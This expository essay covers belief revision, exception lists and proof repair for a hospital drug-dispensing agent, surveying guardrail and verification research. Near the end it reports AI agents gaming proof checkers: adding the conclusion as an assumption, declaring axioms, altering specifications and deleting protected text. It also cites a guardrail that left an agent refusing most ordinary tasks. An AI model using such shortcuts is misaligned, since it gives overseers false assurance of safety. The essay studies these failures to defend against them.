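A hospital might want to protect S from revision. Makinson's screened revision allows this by designating a set of core beliefs that are never removed and accepting new information only if it is consistent with them.

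Suppose S is the hospital's only core belief. S concerns only released doses, so it is consistent with the news that Ann's dose did harm. The hospital therefore accepts the news and keeps S, but it has to reject the log's evidence and conclude that the agent never released her dose. If the hospital also adds the log to the core, the news contradicts the core, and the hospital keeps S by rejecting the news that the dose harmed Ann.

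Rejecting a report is sometimes right. Officials rightly doubted the missile warning from Thule in 1960, and patients sometimes blame their medicine for flu symptoms. Belief revision has several methods for rejecting reports. Semi-revision adds the report to the base, then restores consistency by dropping either the report or the beliefs it contradicts, whichever are worth less. In credibility-limited revision, one decides beforehand which kinds of report to believe. A hospital could reasonably require a doctor's examination before it accepts that a dose did harm. But it shouldn't hold a report to a higher standard just because the report contradicts S. Otherwise S will look better supported the more often it fails.

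The hospital may insist on S as a requirement, though. It then admits that S was false and changes the agent to make S true from now on. *CTL Model Update for System Modifications* (Zhang and Ding, 2011) describes a way to automate this kind of repair. Engineers often describe a system as a diagram of states and the transitions between them, and a program called a model checker checks whether the diagram has a required property. If it doesn't, Zhang and Ding's method changes the diagram as little as possible to give it that property. They tried the method on a microwave oven and a file system.

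Earlier work by Buccafurri and colleagues could only add or remove transitions that were on a list of permitted modifications. Zhang and Ding dropped the list as too inflexible and also allowed changes to states. The hospital would want a list, and it should permit only changes to the cabinet. If the diagram included the patients, one way to restore S would be to delete the transition from "dose taken" to "patient harmed", which is impossible on a real ward.

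Even there, the smallest change can be a bad one, because deleting a single transition can make every state beyond it unreachable. The method could, for example, repair the cabinet by preventing it from ever opening. Zhang and Ding therefore propose an improved version that also keeps as many states as possible reachable.

### Was the old certificate ever right?

Suppose the hospital had certified that S held under version 1. Whether the certificate was wrong from the beginning depends on whether the hospital has learned something about the world or the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, use "revision" only for taking in new information about a static world. They use "update" for bringing beliefs up to date after the world changes, and argue that it needs different postulates from revision.

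The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If you are told that there is a book on the table, you conclude that there is no magazine. You shouldn't conclude this if you are told that somebody has *since put* a book there, because the magazine may already have been on the table.

Update gets this right by treating each possibility separately. If a book was already on the table, nothing changes. If a magazine was there, the smallest change that puts a book on the table leaves the magazine where it is. The table therefore ends up with a book, with or without a magazine. This violates the AGM postulate of vacuity, because the belief "not both" is lost even though the new information was consistent with the old beliefs.

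The two drugs already interacted before Ann took them, so her case calls for revision. The certificate was wrong from the start because H1 was false on the day the hospital issued it. The hospital should check its records for other patients who took both drugs, because S may have failed for them too.

Suppose instead that H1 was true until March, when the manufacturer changed the coating of a tablet and the new coating began to react with a common heart drug. This calls for an update. The certificate was correct for every dose released before March, so the hospital has no reason to search the earlier records. To express this formally, the hospital has to attach dates to its claims, as Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested. H1 as written covers every dose at any time, so one bad tablet in April makes it false, while "H1 for doses released before March" remains true.

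The hospital makes one change of each kind in response to Ann. It revises a belief that was always false by replacing H1 with H2. The engineers change the agent itself by replacing E1 with E2, but E1 still correctly describes how the agent worked until that day.

Update cannot replace revision. Under one of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update, new information that already follows from the old beliefs changes nothing. Everything follows from contradictory beliefs, so a hospital that has simply added Harms(a) to its premises can't remove the contradiction by updating. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) adds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

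After an accident, nobody may know which kind of change is needed. If a patient was hurt in April, the cause could be a new coating or a danger that had been there for years. Similar injuries in last year's records would show that the old certificate was wrong. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the danger is new, especially if only a handful of patients took both drugs. Until the hospital knows, it is safer to assume that the danger is old, because a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary search of the files.

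## How wide should a new exception be?

The hospital learns from Ann's injury that one drug harmed one patient who was also taking a second drug. Many exceptions fit that fact. The hospital could block the first drug for Ann alone, for everyone who takes the second drug, or for everyone who takes any other drug.

To compare these options, suppose that doctors prescribe the first drug to another 1,000 patients, none of them allergic to it. Of these, 300 take nothing else. Twenty take the same second drug as Ann, and ten take a different drug that also interacts with the first. The remaining 670 take drugs that don't interact with it. Assume that every interaction does harm.

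| Who can't have the first drug | Doses released | Patients harmed | Patients refused a harmless dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Everyone on her second drug | 980 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone on any other drug | 300 | 0 | 670 |

E2, which blocks every interacting drug, would do better than all three because it would harm nobody and refuse no harmless dose. But the hospital can use E2 only if it knows which drugs interact. Ann's case revealed only one pair, so the hospital has to learn the other from pharmacology. If the first drug isn't urgent, the hospital could use the widest exception for a day or two while a pharmacist looks up the interactions, and then narrow it.

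### The proof works at any width

Let C(x) be whatever condition the hospital adds to its list. The new exception list and the matching hazard claim are:

- **E_C.** For every x, Blocked(x) if and only if Allergic(x) or C(x).
- **H_C.** For every x, if Prescribed(x) and Harms(x), then Allergic(x) or C(x).

The safety proof holds for every C, as it did for interactions with E2 and H2. A proof checker would therefore accept all three exceptions in the table, each with its own hazard claim.

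Widening the exception C weakens the hazard claim H_C, which makes it more believable. If C covers only Ann, H_C is the claim that the drug harms only allergic patients and Ann, which is false of 30 people in the example. If C covers every dose, H_C is trivially true and the hospital can prove S without knowing any pharmacology, but the cabinet never opens.

The proof is no help in choosing the exception's width, because S and H_C are equivalent once R and E_C hold. Each then means that no prescribed dose is both harmful and unblocked.

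Physicists can make the same empty repair to a conjecture. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) describes a system that tests physics conjectures by running simulations. The system could rescue a refuted conjecture by excluding the conditions under which it failed, but the paper points out that this adds no physical insight. It requires an explicit physical justification for every restriction, and the repaired conjecture must keep the predictions that the counterexample didn't affect.

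A similar requirement to explain the harm would help the hospital decide how wide to make the exception. If Ann's second drug slows the liver enzyme that clears the first one from the blood, the exception should cover other drugs that slow the same enzyme, including some that no patient has yet taken with the first drug.

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes several methods that the philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished for responding to counterexamples in mathematics. In exception-barring, mathematicians narrow the conjecture to exclude the counterexample. In lemma-incorporation, they find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and revise it. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) agrees with Lakatos that exception-barring is inferior, because it ignores the proof and can leave it unclear whether the amended conjecture is true.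 Amending the hospital's claim to "No released dose harms anybody except Ann" would be exception-barring. Tracing the failure to step 4 instead leads the hospital to H1, and to ask why a drug harmed somebody who wasn't allergic to it.

### A test that accepted exceptions of one

An exception can handle Ann's case and still be too narrow or too wide, so a test of exceptions must also check other patients. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) builds a test of this kind from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes and their products do. Each task gives an AI model a small theory in the defeasible logic of Antoniou and colleagues. The model must supply a missing fact, a missing rule, or an exception to a prediction that conflicts with an observation. A program then recomputes all of the edited theory's predictions.

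Their example is a theory that birds fly, contradicted by one penguin. Exempting only that penguin leaves the theory wrong about other penguins, while exempting all birds discards correct predictions about sparrows.

Let q be the challenged prediction. The dataset's first acceptance condition has two parts:

- The edited theory no longer predicts q.
- It still predicts everything else that the old theory predicted.

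Suppose the hospital's theory covers three patients on the first drug. Ann and Eve also take the second drug, and Finn takes a vitamin tablet. The theory predicts that all three doses are harmless, but Ann's injury casts doubt on the prediction about her. An exception for Ann alone satisfies the first condition. An exception for everyone on the second drug would protect Eve, but it fails the condition because it also withdraws the prediction about her.

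The stricter condition adds a set T of further predictions that the exception must withdraw:

- The predictions that disappear are exactly q and the members of T.

If T contains the prediction about Eve's dose, the exception for Ann alone fails because it leaves that prediction in place. An exception for everyone on any other product fails because it withdraws the prediction about Finn. The exception for everyone on the second drug passes, as does any other permitted exception with the same effect.

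Cooper and colleagues found that the first condition was weak when they tested it on a panel of 336 tasks, 36 of which asked for exceptions. Simple symbolic repairs, which are mechanical and use no language model, solved all 336. The researchers traced this to the dataset, where each of the 3,144,222 rule conditions is a single fact about one entity. A program can therefore copy this form to write an exception for one entity without working out what kind of thing the entity is.

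The panel also provided little information about the six language models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 of the 336 tasks with one prompt style and all of them with the other. Of the 4,032 answers from all six models, 1,054 failed, but 1,018 of those broke the required format or hit the length limit, and only 36 were correctly formatted and still wrong.

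The program can reject an exception that is too wide, but it lets through one that is too narrow. When the researchers submitted deliberately over-broad exceptions for the 36 exception tasks, 34 of them destroyed other predictions, and the program rejected all 34.

In late October 2026 the stricter test was still under development, and no model had been tested on it. Its answer key will come from the Gene Ontology's curated statements about which groups of species a term can apply to. A hospital has no such key, because it is still trying to find out whether Eve's dose belongs in T.

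### Learning the width from feedback

Records of what happened to other patients can partly replace an answer key. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses such feedback to revise a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses each action an AI agent proposes. A language model first turns the proposed action into a typed event, a form with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The entries come from fixed lists of values, which include "unknown".

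A rule consists of conditions on these entries and a decision. For example, one rule blocks sending confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation. If no rule applies to an event, the policy abstains and a fallback, such as a second language model, can decide.

Two definitions control how the policy may change:

- Two rules **conflict** if they give opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies both.
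- A new policy **regresses** on a recorded event if the old policy decided it correctly and the new one doesn't.

Cedar lets a forbid policy overlap a permit policy, and the forbid policy takes precedence. VEPA treats the overlap itself as an error, so adding an exception to a general rule requires changing that rule too.

After each batch of feedback in VEPA, a language model proposes up to 30 sets of edits. An edit can add, delete, or rewrite a rule, split one into narrower rules, or merge several into one. A verifier that contains no language model rejects any candidate policy with malformed or conflicting rules. The system scores each surviving candidate on repairing past failures and on avoiding regressions, then adopts the one whose lower score is highest, so an adopted policy can still cause some regressions.

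### Splitting the drug rule

In this format, the hospital's original rule might be:

- Allow if prescribed = yes and allergy = no.

Ann's event satisfies the rule, but the feedback on it is "refuse". The hospital can't simply add "refuse if interaction = yes", because her event would satisfy both rules. A Split replaces the old rule with two:

- Allow if prescribed = yes, allergy = no and interaction = no.
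- Refuse if prescribed = yes, allergy = no and interaction = yes.

No event can satisfy both of these, so the verifier accepts them.

Suppose the old rule had also released 80 doses that did no harm. For 60 of them a pharmacist had ruled out an interaction, and for the other 20 the entry is "unknown". Neither new rule covers those 20, so the policy now abstains on them, which counts as 20 regressions. The language model could avoid this by changing the first rule's last condition to "interaction is not yes", because "unknown" is not "yes". But the agent would then release the drug to patients whom nobody had checked. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the language model not to let missing information satisfy a negative condition by accident, but with these records the version that lets it do so gets the better regression score.

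The records are also evidence against the widest exception. If 50 of the 80 patients were taking some other drug, a rule that refused all such patients would regress 50 times. The instructions exclude the narrowest exception, one for Ann's dose alone, because they don't allow a rule to mention an event's identifier.

A rule that passes the verifier still has no force until enough evidence supports it. Let s be the number of recorded events that agree with the rule, and c the number that contradict it. Before seeing any evidence, VEPA treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the evidence, the distribution of the rule's error rate is Beta(1 + c, 1 + s), and the rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. If nothing contradicts the rule, the probability that its error rate is above 5% is

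- 0.95^(s + 1),

which first drops below one half when s is 13. A rule with one contradiction needs about 32 supporting cases, and a rule with two needs about 51.

The new allow rule becomes active at once because VEPA scores a changed rule on all the past events that fit it, and 60 do. The refuse rule has only Ann's case, so it stays inactive. No active rule covers the next patient like her, so the decision goes to the fallback. This is sensible if the fallback is a pharmacist. Otherwise, the hospital should lower the threshold for activating refuse rules, which the method permits, rather than wait for twelve more injuries before the rule takes effect.

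A hospital would also struggle to collect the evidence, because when it withholds a dose, it doesn't find out whether the dose would have done harm. The benchmarks, by contrast, include the right answer for refused actions as well as allowed ones.

The threshold for allow rules is low for a hospital. A rule with 13 supporting cases still has a 49% chance of erring more than 5% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the policy could grow quickly from sparse feedback. They also note that the evidence for a rule can look stronger than it is, because the cases that support the rule may be the ones that suggested it.

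### How well the evolving policy worked

VEPA was tested on 3,293 recorded agent episodes from the benchmarks ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. In each round the guardrail judged new events, then received the correct answers for half of them and updated its rules.

They compared it with a language model without memory, two classical rule-learning programs (RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree), and two guardrails that store their lessons in ordinary language, AGrail and the system from *LiSA* (2026). The *LiSA* system is also designed to control how widely a lesson applies. It combines broad policies with narrow local rules for when similar cases need different decisions, and it did moderately better than a method that learned only broad policies.

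The table gives results for a stream that mixed all three benchmarks. F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on allowing and refusing, and a perfect score is 1. The regression rate is the share of initially correct decisions that later became wrong.

| Method | Final F1 | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| *LiSA* | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
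| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA still scored highest when the researchers flipped a tenth of the feedback labels (0.81, against 0.77 for the next best guardrail) and when they revealed only 5% of the answers (0.79 against 0.74). Over 30 rounds it scored 0.85 to LiSA's 0.81, but that lead is less certain because the scores varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between runs. Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03.

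The F1 scores in the table somewhat overstate VEPA's performance because they count only the events that its active rules covered. On the separate benchmarks, those rules covered 80% to 89% of events by the final round. The comparison is still informative, since VEPA also came first when a language model handled the remaining events and the researchers counted every event.

VEPA's guarantees apply only after a language model has filled in the form. If the model wrongly enters "interaction = no" for Ann, the verified rule will release her dose. The list of fields is also fixed before deployment. Version 1 of the hospital's rules had no concept of an interaction, so no edits could have produced the right exception until somebody added a field for it. For exceptions that nobody foresaw, the fixed list seems a more serious limit than the occasional misreading.

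The conflict check covers every event that the form can describe, but the regression check covers only recorded ones. A policy can pass both and still release a harmful dose in a combination that hasn't come up yet. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap by using a solver to check each policy update against fixed safety assertions over every record in a finite domain. The solver returns any violation as a counterexample. But somebody has to write those assertions first, and a hospital that hadn't thought of interactions wouldn't have written one about them.

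ActGov also reports a clear case of refusing too much. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded against an agent governed by policies learned on a different benchmark, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks. With policies learned on AgentDyn itself, it completed 60%.

### Adding models or changing priorities

Once the hospital has chosen a width, it has to put the exception into its rules. Slota and Leite treat a rule as the set of its models, the situations compatible with it, and an exception as extra models added to that set. Suppose the rule for a prescribed dose is simply "Released", and an update states "not Released if Interacts and WeakKidneys". In the simplest version of their method, the models added to the old rule are those of the situations in which the update contradicts it. No single rule may have the resulting set of models, but two rules together can:

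- Released if not Interacts.
- Released if not WeakKidneys.

The old rule still applies wherever the new one doesn't contradict it. The exception is therefore as wide as the condition someone wrote for it, whether it covers one patient or half the ward.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, keep the facts and rules fixed and change only which rule outranks which. They had lawyers in mind, who can't rewrite the law but can argue that one norm prevails over another. In one of their examples, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis ask for assisted reproduction to have a healthy child. An Italian statute allows the treatment only for sterility, and a judge refuses the request, ranking the statute above the medical practice of other European countries. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, and the couple can go ahead.

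The hospital could use this method for pharmacists' approvals. If it has the rules "withhold an interacting drug" and "release a drug that a pharmacist has approved", it can release approved doses by ranking the second above the first. But the change affects every dose that both rules cover, so the hospital can't make the exception narrower without rewriting a rule.

Sometimes no ranking of the rules gives the desired result. Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a ranking exists is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time. They also proved that changing the ranking cannot overturn a conclusion if no rule could ever be used against it or against the steps leading to it. This was true of Ann's dose. She had no allergy, and version 1 contained no other reason to withhold a drug, so the agent would have released the dose under any ranking.

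## How is a proof repaired after the rules change?

The hospital has now replaced exception E1 with E2, which also blocks interacting drugs. H2, under which a prescribed dose harms only patients with an allergy or an interaction, replaces the refuted H1. When the engineers rerun the proof checker, it rejects the old proof. The theorem may now be false, or it may be true but need a new argument, or the old argument may still work and only the proof file may need editing.

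All of these can happen at the hospital, depending on how much of the change the engineers have made:

- **Old list, new hazard claim (E1 and H2).** The theorem is false. Ann's case is compatible with both premises, and the agent releases the dose.
- **New list, old hazard claim (E2 and H1).** The theorem is true for the old reason, because an allergy still blocks a dose. But a proof file written for version 1 expects to find only "Allergic" in the definition of Blocked. It finds "Allergic or Interacts" and stops.
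- **Both new (E2 and H2).** The theorem is true, but the old argument rules out only allergies, and H2 allows interactions as a second cause of harm.

The checker's error message may look much the same each time, but a counterexample shows that the theorem is false, and the hospital can search for one exhaustively. A dose is either prescribed or not, and allergy, interaction and harm are each either present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. For each combination, the rules determine whether the agent blocks or releases the dose. With E1 and H2, only Ann's combination violates S. With E2 and H2, none does. Every premise concerns one dose at a time, so checking the 16 combinations proves the theorem for all doses.

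The hospital could therefore discard its old proof and rerun the search, as Cedar's users rerun a solver after each policy change. This works for any finite rule base that a solver can handle.

A counterexample refutes the theorem, but it may not describe a possible patient. If the hospital adds the cardiac-arrest rule and no new premise, the search will find a harmful emergency dose with no prescription, allergy or interaction. Only a pharmacologist can judge whether such a dose exists. If it doesn't, the hospital can add a premise that excludes it, but it will then be proving a different theorem.

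Repair matters for proofs that no solver can find by itself. People write these with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Coq (since renamed Rocq) that checks each step. The proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took over 20 person-years and runs to more than a million lines, according to *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021). Ringer also quotes a 1977 critique, according to which there is "no reason to believe" that verifying a modified program is easier than verifying the original. *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, by the verification company Galois, reports that automated tools in industry can often recheck a program within seconds of a small edit. But once programmers restructure the code enough, an expert has to rebuild the inside of the proof by hand, even if the code has no bugs.

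### The drug proof, version 1 to version 2

Suppose the hospital's proof is part of a large development of this kind. The engineers would divide it into lemmas, so that other proofs can use the pieces:

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lemma | A released dose is prescribed and not blocked | Same | None |
| Clearance lemma | An unblocked dose involves no allergy | An unblocked dose involves no allergy and no interaction | New statement, proved from E2 |
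| Hazard claim | H1 | H2 | Evidence from pharmacology |
| Safety theorem | No released dose harms the patient | Same | New last step |

In the new last step, H2 leaves two possible causes of harm, and the clearance lemma excludes both.

Other theorems that used the old clearance lemma need only a small edit. For example, the proof that an allergic patient never gets the drug can use just the first half of the new lemma.

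Engineers can also write the proof so that it doesn't break when an exception is added. Let Listed(x) mean that at least one condition on the exception list applies to x. The agent blocks a dose if and only if Listed(x), and the hazard claim is that a prescribed dose does harm only if Listed(x). The safety proof then doesn't mention allergies or interactions, and adding an exception requires editing only the definition of Listed. Galois recommends this kind of separation between the properties that correctness depends on and those that only reflect how the code is arranged. The drawback for the hospital is that editing the definition also changes the hazard claim, and the checker can accept the proof without anyone having looked at the new claim.

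### Tools that use the old proof

When a proof breaks, ordinary proof automation searches for a new one from scratch. Ringer defines proof repair as automation that also identifies how the system has changed and uses that information to fix the proof.

In Coq, an engineer writes a script of high-level commands, such as "use induction", which Coq compiles into a proof term, a complete and detailed record of the argument. Ringer's tools work on proof terms because a script leaves out much of the information a program would need. One tool compares the old and new versions of a proof that somebody has already fixed, extracts the difference, and generalises it into a patch for other proofs that the same change broke. If 40 of the hospital's theorems used the old clearance lemma, an engineer might repair one by hand and let such a tool try the same repair on the other 39.

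Another tool transports proofs between equivalent types of data. Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, call two types equivalent if there are functions between them that undo each other. Their simplest example is a list, which Coq defines as either empty or an element placed in front of another list. Swapping the order of these two clauses changes nothing mathematically, but it breaks a standard proof about reversing lists. The proof's short script has six groups of commands, which can be arranged in 720 ways, and even the right arrangement fails without further edits. The tool instead translates the proof term and then suggests a new script. It can repair Coq's whole standard module on lists this way.

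The versions of a rule base before and after a new exception are usually not equivalent. Version 2 distinguishes a dose that interacts from one that doesn't, while version 1 treats them alike, so translating version 2 into version 1 and back loses the difference. Ringer and colleagues' tool can handle some changes that add information, such as replacing lists with lists that carry their length. The engineer has to prove the extra facts about lengths, and the tool does the rest. For the hospital, the engineer would have to prove the facts about interactions, which are the only hard part.

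Both of these tools repair proofs after changes to definitions and statements. *Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries* (Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, 2023) deals with changes to the program when the specification stays the same. The difficulty is usually that a rewritten loop needs a new loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop, and finding one automatically is hard.

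The tool Sisyphus runs the old and new programs on the same random input and matches the points where their variables hold similar values. It then assembles candidate invariants from pieces of the old proof, tests them on actual runs, and discards those that fail. One function had about 620 billion candidates, but Sisyphus could test their parts separately and finished in under a minute. It leaves any steps it can't prove to a person.

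Gopinathan and colleagues tried Sisyphus on 14 programs, ten of them from popular libraries. Every invariant it chose was correct. Finishing the repaired proofs by hand took at most 18 minutes per program, whereas specifying and proving the originals had taken between ten minutes and five hours. The comparison slightly favors the tool because the repaired proofs didn't need a new specification.

Sisyphus fails if the new invariant needs a concept that the old proof never used. One rewritten function collected its data in batches, so its invariant needed an operation for joining a list of lists, which the old proof didn't contain. The hospital would have the same problem, because nothing in version 1 mentions interactions.

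### Proofs that break when the program behaves the same

Some proofs break even when a change to the program doesn't affect what it does. To measure how many, Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, mechanically rewrote 185 small programs and kept only the 458 variants that Lean could prove equivalent to the originals. They then reran the old proof, unchanged, on each variant. They call this test RefactorProof.

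The structural changes moved some of a program's code into a separate helper function. Averaged over programs, only 4.3% of the reference proofs supplied with the benchmark still worked afterwards, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of the proofs written by three language models specialised for theorem proving. All the proofs still worked after a trivial change that gave a program's result a temporary name.

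If a programmer moves the hospital's allergy test into a function called AllergyCheck, a proof that begins by replacing Blocked with its definition can fail, because the definition now contains the name AllergyCheck instead of the test itself. Of the 46 reference proofs, 45 begin this way. Adding the new function's name to the command that does the replacing is often enough to repair the proof. Mandiga and Li tried this one-word edit on the failures where it was possible, and it repaired 51 of 54 reference proofs and 58 of 85 proofs by the models.

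No style of proof still worked after every change. Some of the models' proofs first state that the function equals its body, which Lean can confirm by definition. In all six tasks where such proofs occurred, they still worked after the move to a helper function. They failed in all three tasks where the rewrite changed the body itself, for example by replacing a + b with b + a. Proofs that let Lean simplify the function automatically still worked after such rewrites in 17 of 19 tasks.

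The comparison between people and models deserves less weight than the finding that the proofs are brittle. The reference proofs cover only 46 easy programs, and nobody wrote them to withstand later changes. The models were small by the standards of October 2026, and with five attempts each they could prove only 14% to 16% of the tasks in the first place.

A new exception is a harder case than any of these. Every variant in RefactorProof computes the same results as the original, so the property must still be true and only the proof can need repair. The hospital wrote version 2 of its agent to treat Ann differently than version 1 does, so the property itself may no longer be true. The one-word edits suggest that a broken script is easy to fix, but they don't show how hard it is to find a new argument.

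### A garbage collector whose invariant became false

A better comparison for Ann's case is CertiGC, a verified garbage collector. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer uses. CertiGC sorts objects by age and usually clears out the young ones, since most objects are needed only briefly. It first copies the young objects that are still in use elsewhere in memory. It finds them by following pointers, which are references from one object to another.

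The original proof assumed that no old object points to a newer one. This held as long as programs couldn't modify an object after creating it. The developers then wanted to allow modification, which lets a program make an old object point to a newer one. A garbage collector that doesn't scan the old object can miss that pointer and destroy data the program still needs.

The collector now records pointers from old objects to younger ones and follows them too. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how the proof was repaired. The old invariant, "no old object points to a younger one", had become false, so it had to be replaced with "every pointer from an old object to a younger one is on record". The change from H1 to H2 is similar, since H2 also allows for something that H1 excluded. But engineers can make the new invariant true, unlike H2, because the software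 records each pointer when the program creates it.

People had prepared the ground since November 2024. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then worked on the proof from April 22 to May 3, 2026:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time Codex was active | 59.3 hours |
| Prompts from the human engineer | 415 |
| Tool calls by Codex | 13,305 |
| Lines added | 13,340 |
| Lines removed | 3,557 |

That is about seven prompts an hour, so the engineer was supervising closely. Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition, and Wang decided it was the right one. Much of the remaining work was showing that each part of the collector preserves the invariant, which is tedious for a person but suits an agent that can keep trying. Wang had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the figures how much time Codex saved.

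Coq accepted the main theorem on April 29. Two days later, an audit found the old assumption still among the conditions that the collector's specification imposed on memory. The proof was valid, but its guarantee wouldn't apply to a program that violated those conditions, as one using the new feature could. The hospital would be in the same position if it adopted E2 and forgot to replace H1.

### Repairing a proof with counterexamples

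Counterexamples can also guide the repair. In a large proof, the false statement is often a badly chosen intermediate one, while the program and its specification are fine.

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A function reads a list of daily share prices and finds the largest profit from buying once and selling later. The proof relies on the claim that, at every stage, the best profit found so far is at least as large as any profit in the whole list. For the prices 5, 3 and 7, the best profit so far is 0 before the program has read anything, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would yield 2. The program is correct, but the claim should have covered only the days already read, as the counterexample makes clear.

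Sun and colleagues trained a language model, TopoVerus, to write a counterexample before it attempts a repair. In training, a repair earned a reward only if it left the program and its specification unchanged, and most of the reward depended on whether Verus accepted the result. On a test of 471 problems, with up to ten revisions per attempt, the model solved 61.6% in one attempt and 72.2% within three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025 and the best of the models they compared it with, scored about six percentage points lower on both measures.

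The counterexamples seem to help. Before any reinforcement learning, a version trained to give them solved 50.5% of the problems, against 39.3% for one trained to explain the error in prose. But on the 53 problems taken from real systems software, TopoVerus solved only 30.2% in one attempt and Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.5%. TopoVerus can also invent a counterexample that doesn't work. This does little harm during a repair, because Verus checks the final proof, but a hospital shouldn't conclude that its safety property is false until somebody has checked the counterexample. An earlier system, *ExVerus* (2026), has a language model write queries for a solver, which searches for the counterexamples, at an average cost of four cents per task.

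### Repairs that weaken the theorem

Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to repair the safety proof, and the agent gets stuck on the case where an interaction causes the harm. It could still get the proof accepted in several ways:

- Add the premise that no released dose harms the patient.
- Add the premise that no patient takes interacting drugs.
- Redefine Harms so that injuries from interactions don't count.
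- Declare the missing case as an axiom.

The checker would be right to accept any of these, because the new conclusion follows from the new premises, but the theorem no longer protects patients like Ann.

Agents repair proofs in practice. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes writing the specifications for a small program and leaving the code and proofs to an agent. The agent was good at fixing proofs after a change, and when it decided something was unprovable, it offered useful counterexamples. But it also altered specifications and assumed lemmas it should have proved. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct.

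In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle, including three about defeasible logic, and tried five ways of organising the repair. Isabelle accepted the final proof in 144 of 180 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text that it had no permission to change. In one, it had added the conclusion as an assumption, and in the other five it had deleted protected text near the proof. All six were among the 69 accepted proofs from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try again after a failure.

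Woodcock and colleagues therefore accept a repair only if it passes two separate tests:

- Isabelle accepts the new files.
- The new files differ from the old ones only where a written contract allows it.

For an ordinary repair, the contract allows changes only between two markers around the proof, and every byte outside them must stay the same. The model also may not use commands that skip a proof or add an axiom. A simpler precaution is to show the model only the proof and let it return only a new proof. This produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations. The comparable setup with access to the whole file produced 31 valid repairs and three violations, so the restriction seems well worth using despite the two fewer valid repairs.

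### Checking the statement as well as the proof

Freezing the text of the theorem isn't enough if an agent can change the definitions of its words. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI models on open mathematical problems, uses the comparison tool from the Lean Language Reference. The tool compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy. It would therefore detect a change to the definition of Harms or of Listed, the word that makes the hospital's proof so easy to maintain.

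Other projects check for suspicious premises. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a program that compares the words in a theorem's premises with those in its conclusion and raises an error if they are too similar. This should catch the premise that no released dose does harm. It would probably miss the premise that nobody takes interacting drugs, which shares few words with the conclusion. *TLA-Verus* (2026) adds a second language model as a reviewer, which starts without the first one's conversation. Scripts prevent the agent that writes the proof from editing the specification or assuming a contradiction, and the proof enters the main version only after the reviewer accepts it.

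After a new exception, though, the statement has to change. The hospital can't freeze H1, since H1 is the problem. It should get H2 approved first, write the new theorem using H2, freeze the theorem, and only then let an agent work on the proof. Woodcock and colleagues similarly recommend widening the contract explicitly when a repair requires a new statement.

The people who approve the statement need to be able to find it. Spiwack warns that changes to important statements are easy to overlook among hundreds of edited proof lines, and advises keeping those statements apart from the long proofs. Wang's rules for Codex had the same purpose. Codex could add lemmas freely, but had to discuss any new definition and could add a condition to the specification only with evidence that the program required it.

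Strengthening a condition is sometimes legitimate. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent found a counterexample to a lemma about the size of a number, because the lemma's precondition was too weak. The agent replaced the precondition with a tighter bound that held where the program used the lemma, so the final theorem was no weaker. A premise like "no patient takes interacting drugs" is different, because nothing in the hospital guarantees it.

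The hospital can also test a repaired theorem by breaking the rules on purpose. Woodcock and colleagues mention TLA-Prover, a system that uses such deliberate errors to detect invariants that hold only trivially. The engineers would put the old list, E1, back into version 2 and change nothing else. A solver should then find Ann's case as a counterexample. If it finds none, something other than the exception list is ruling her out. All four of the agent's shortcuts would fail this test, and so would a theorem that still relied on H1. If the development is too large for a solver, the engineers would have to construct the counterexample themselves, since the proof might fail with the old list only because the wording had changed.

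## Can a guarantee name the exception list it depends on?

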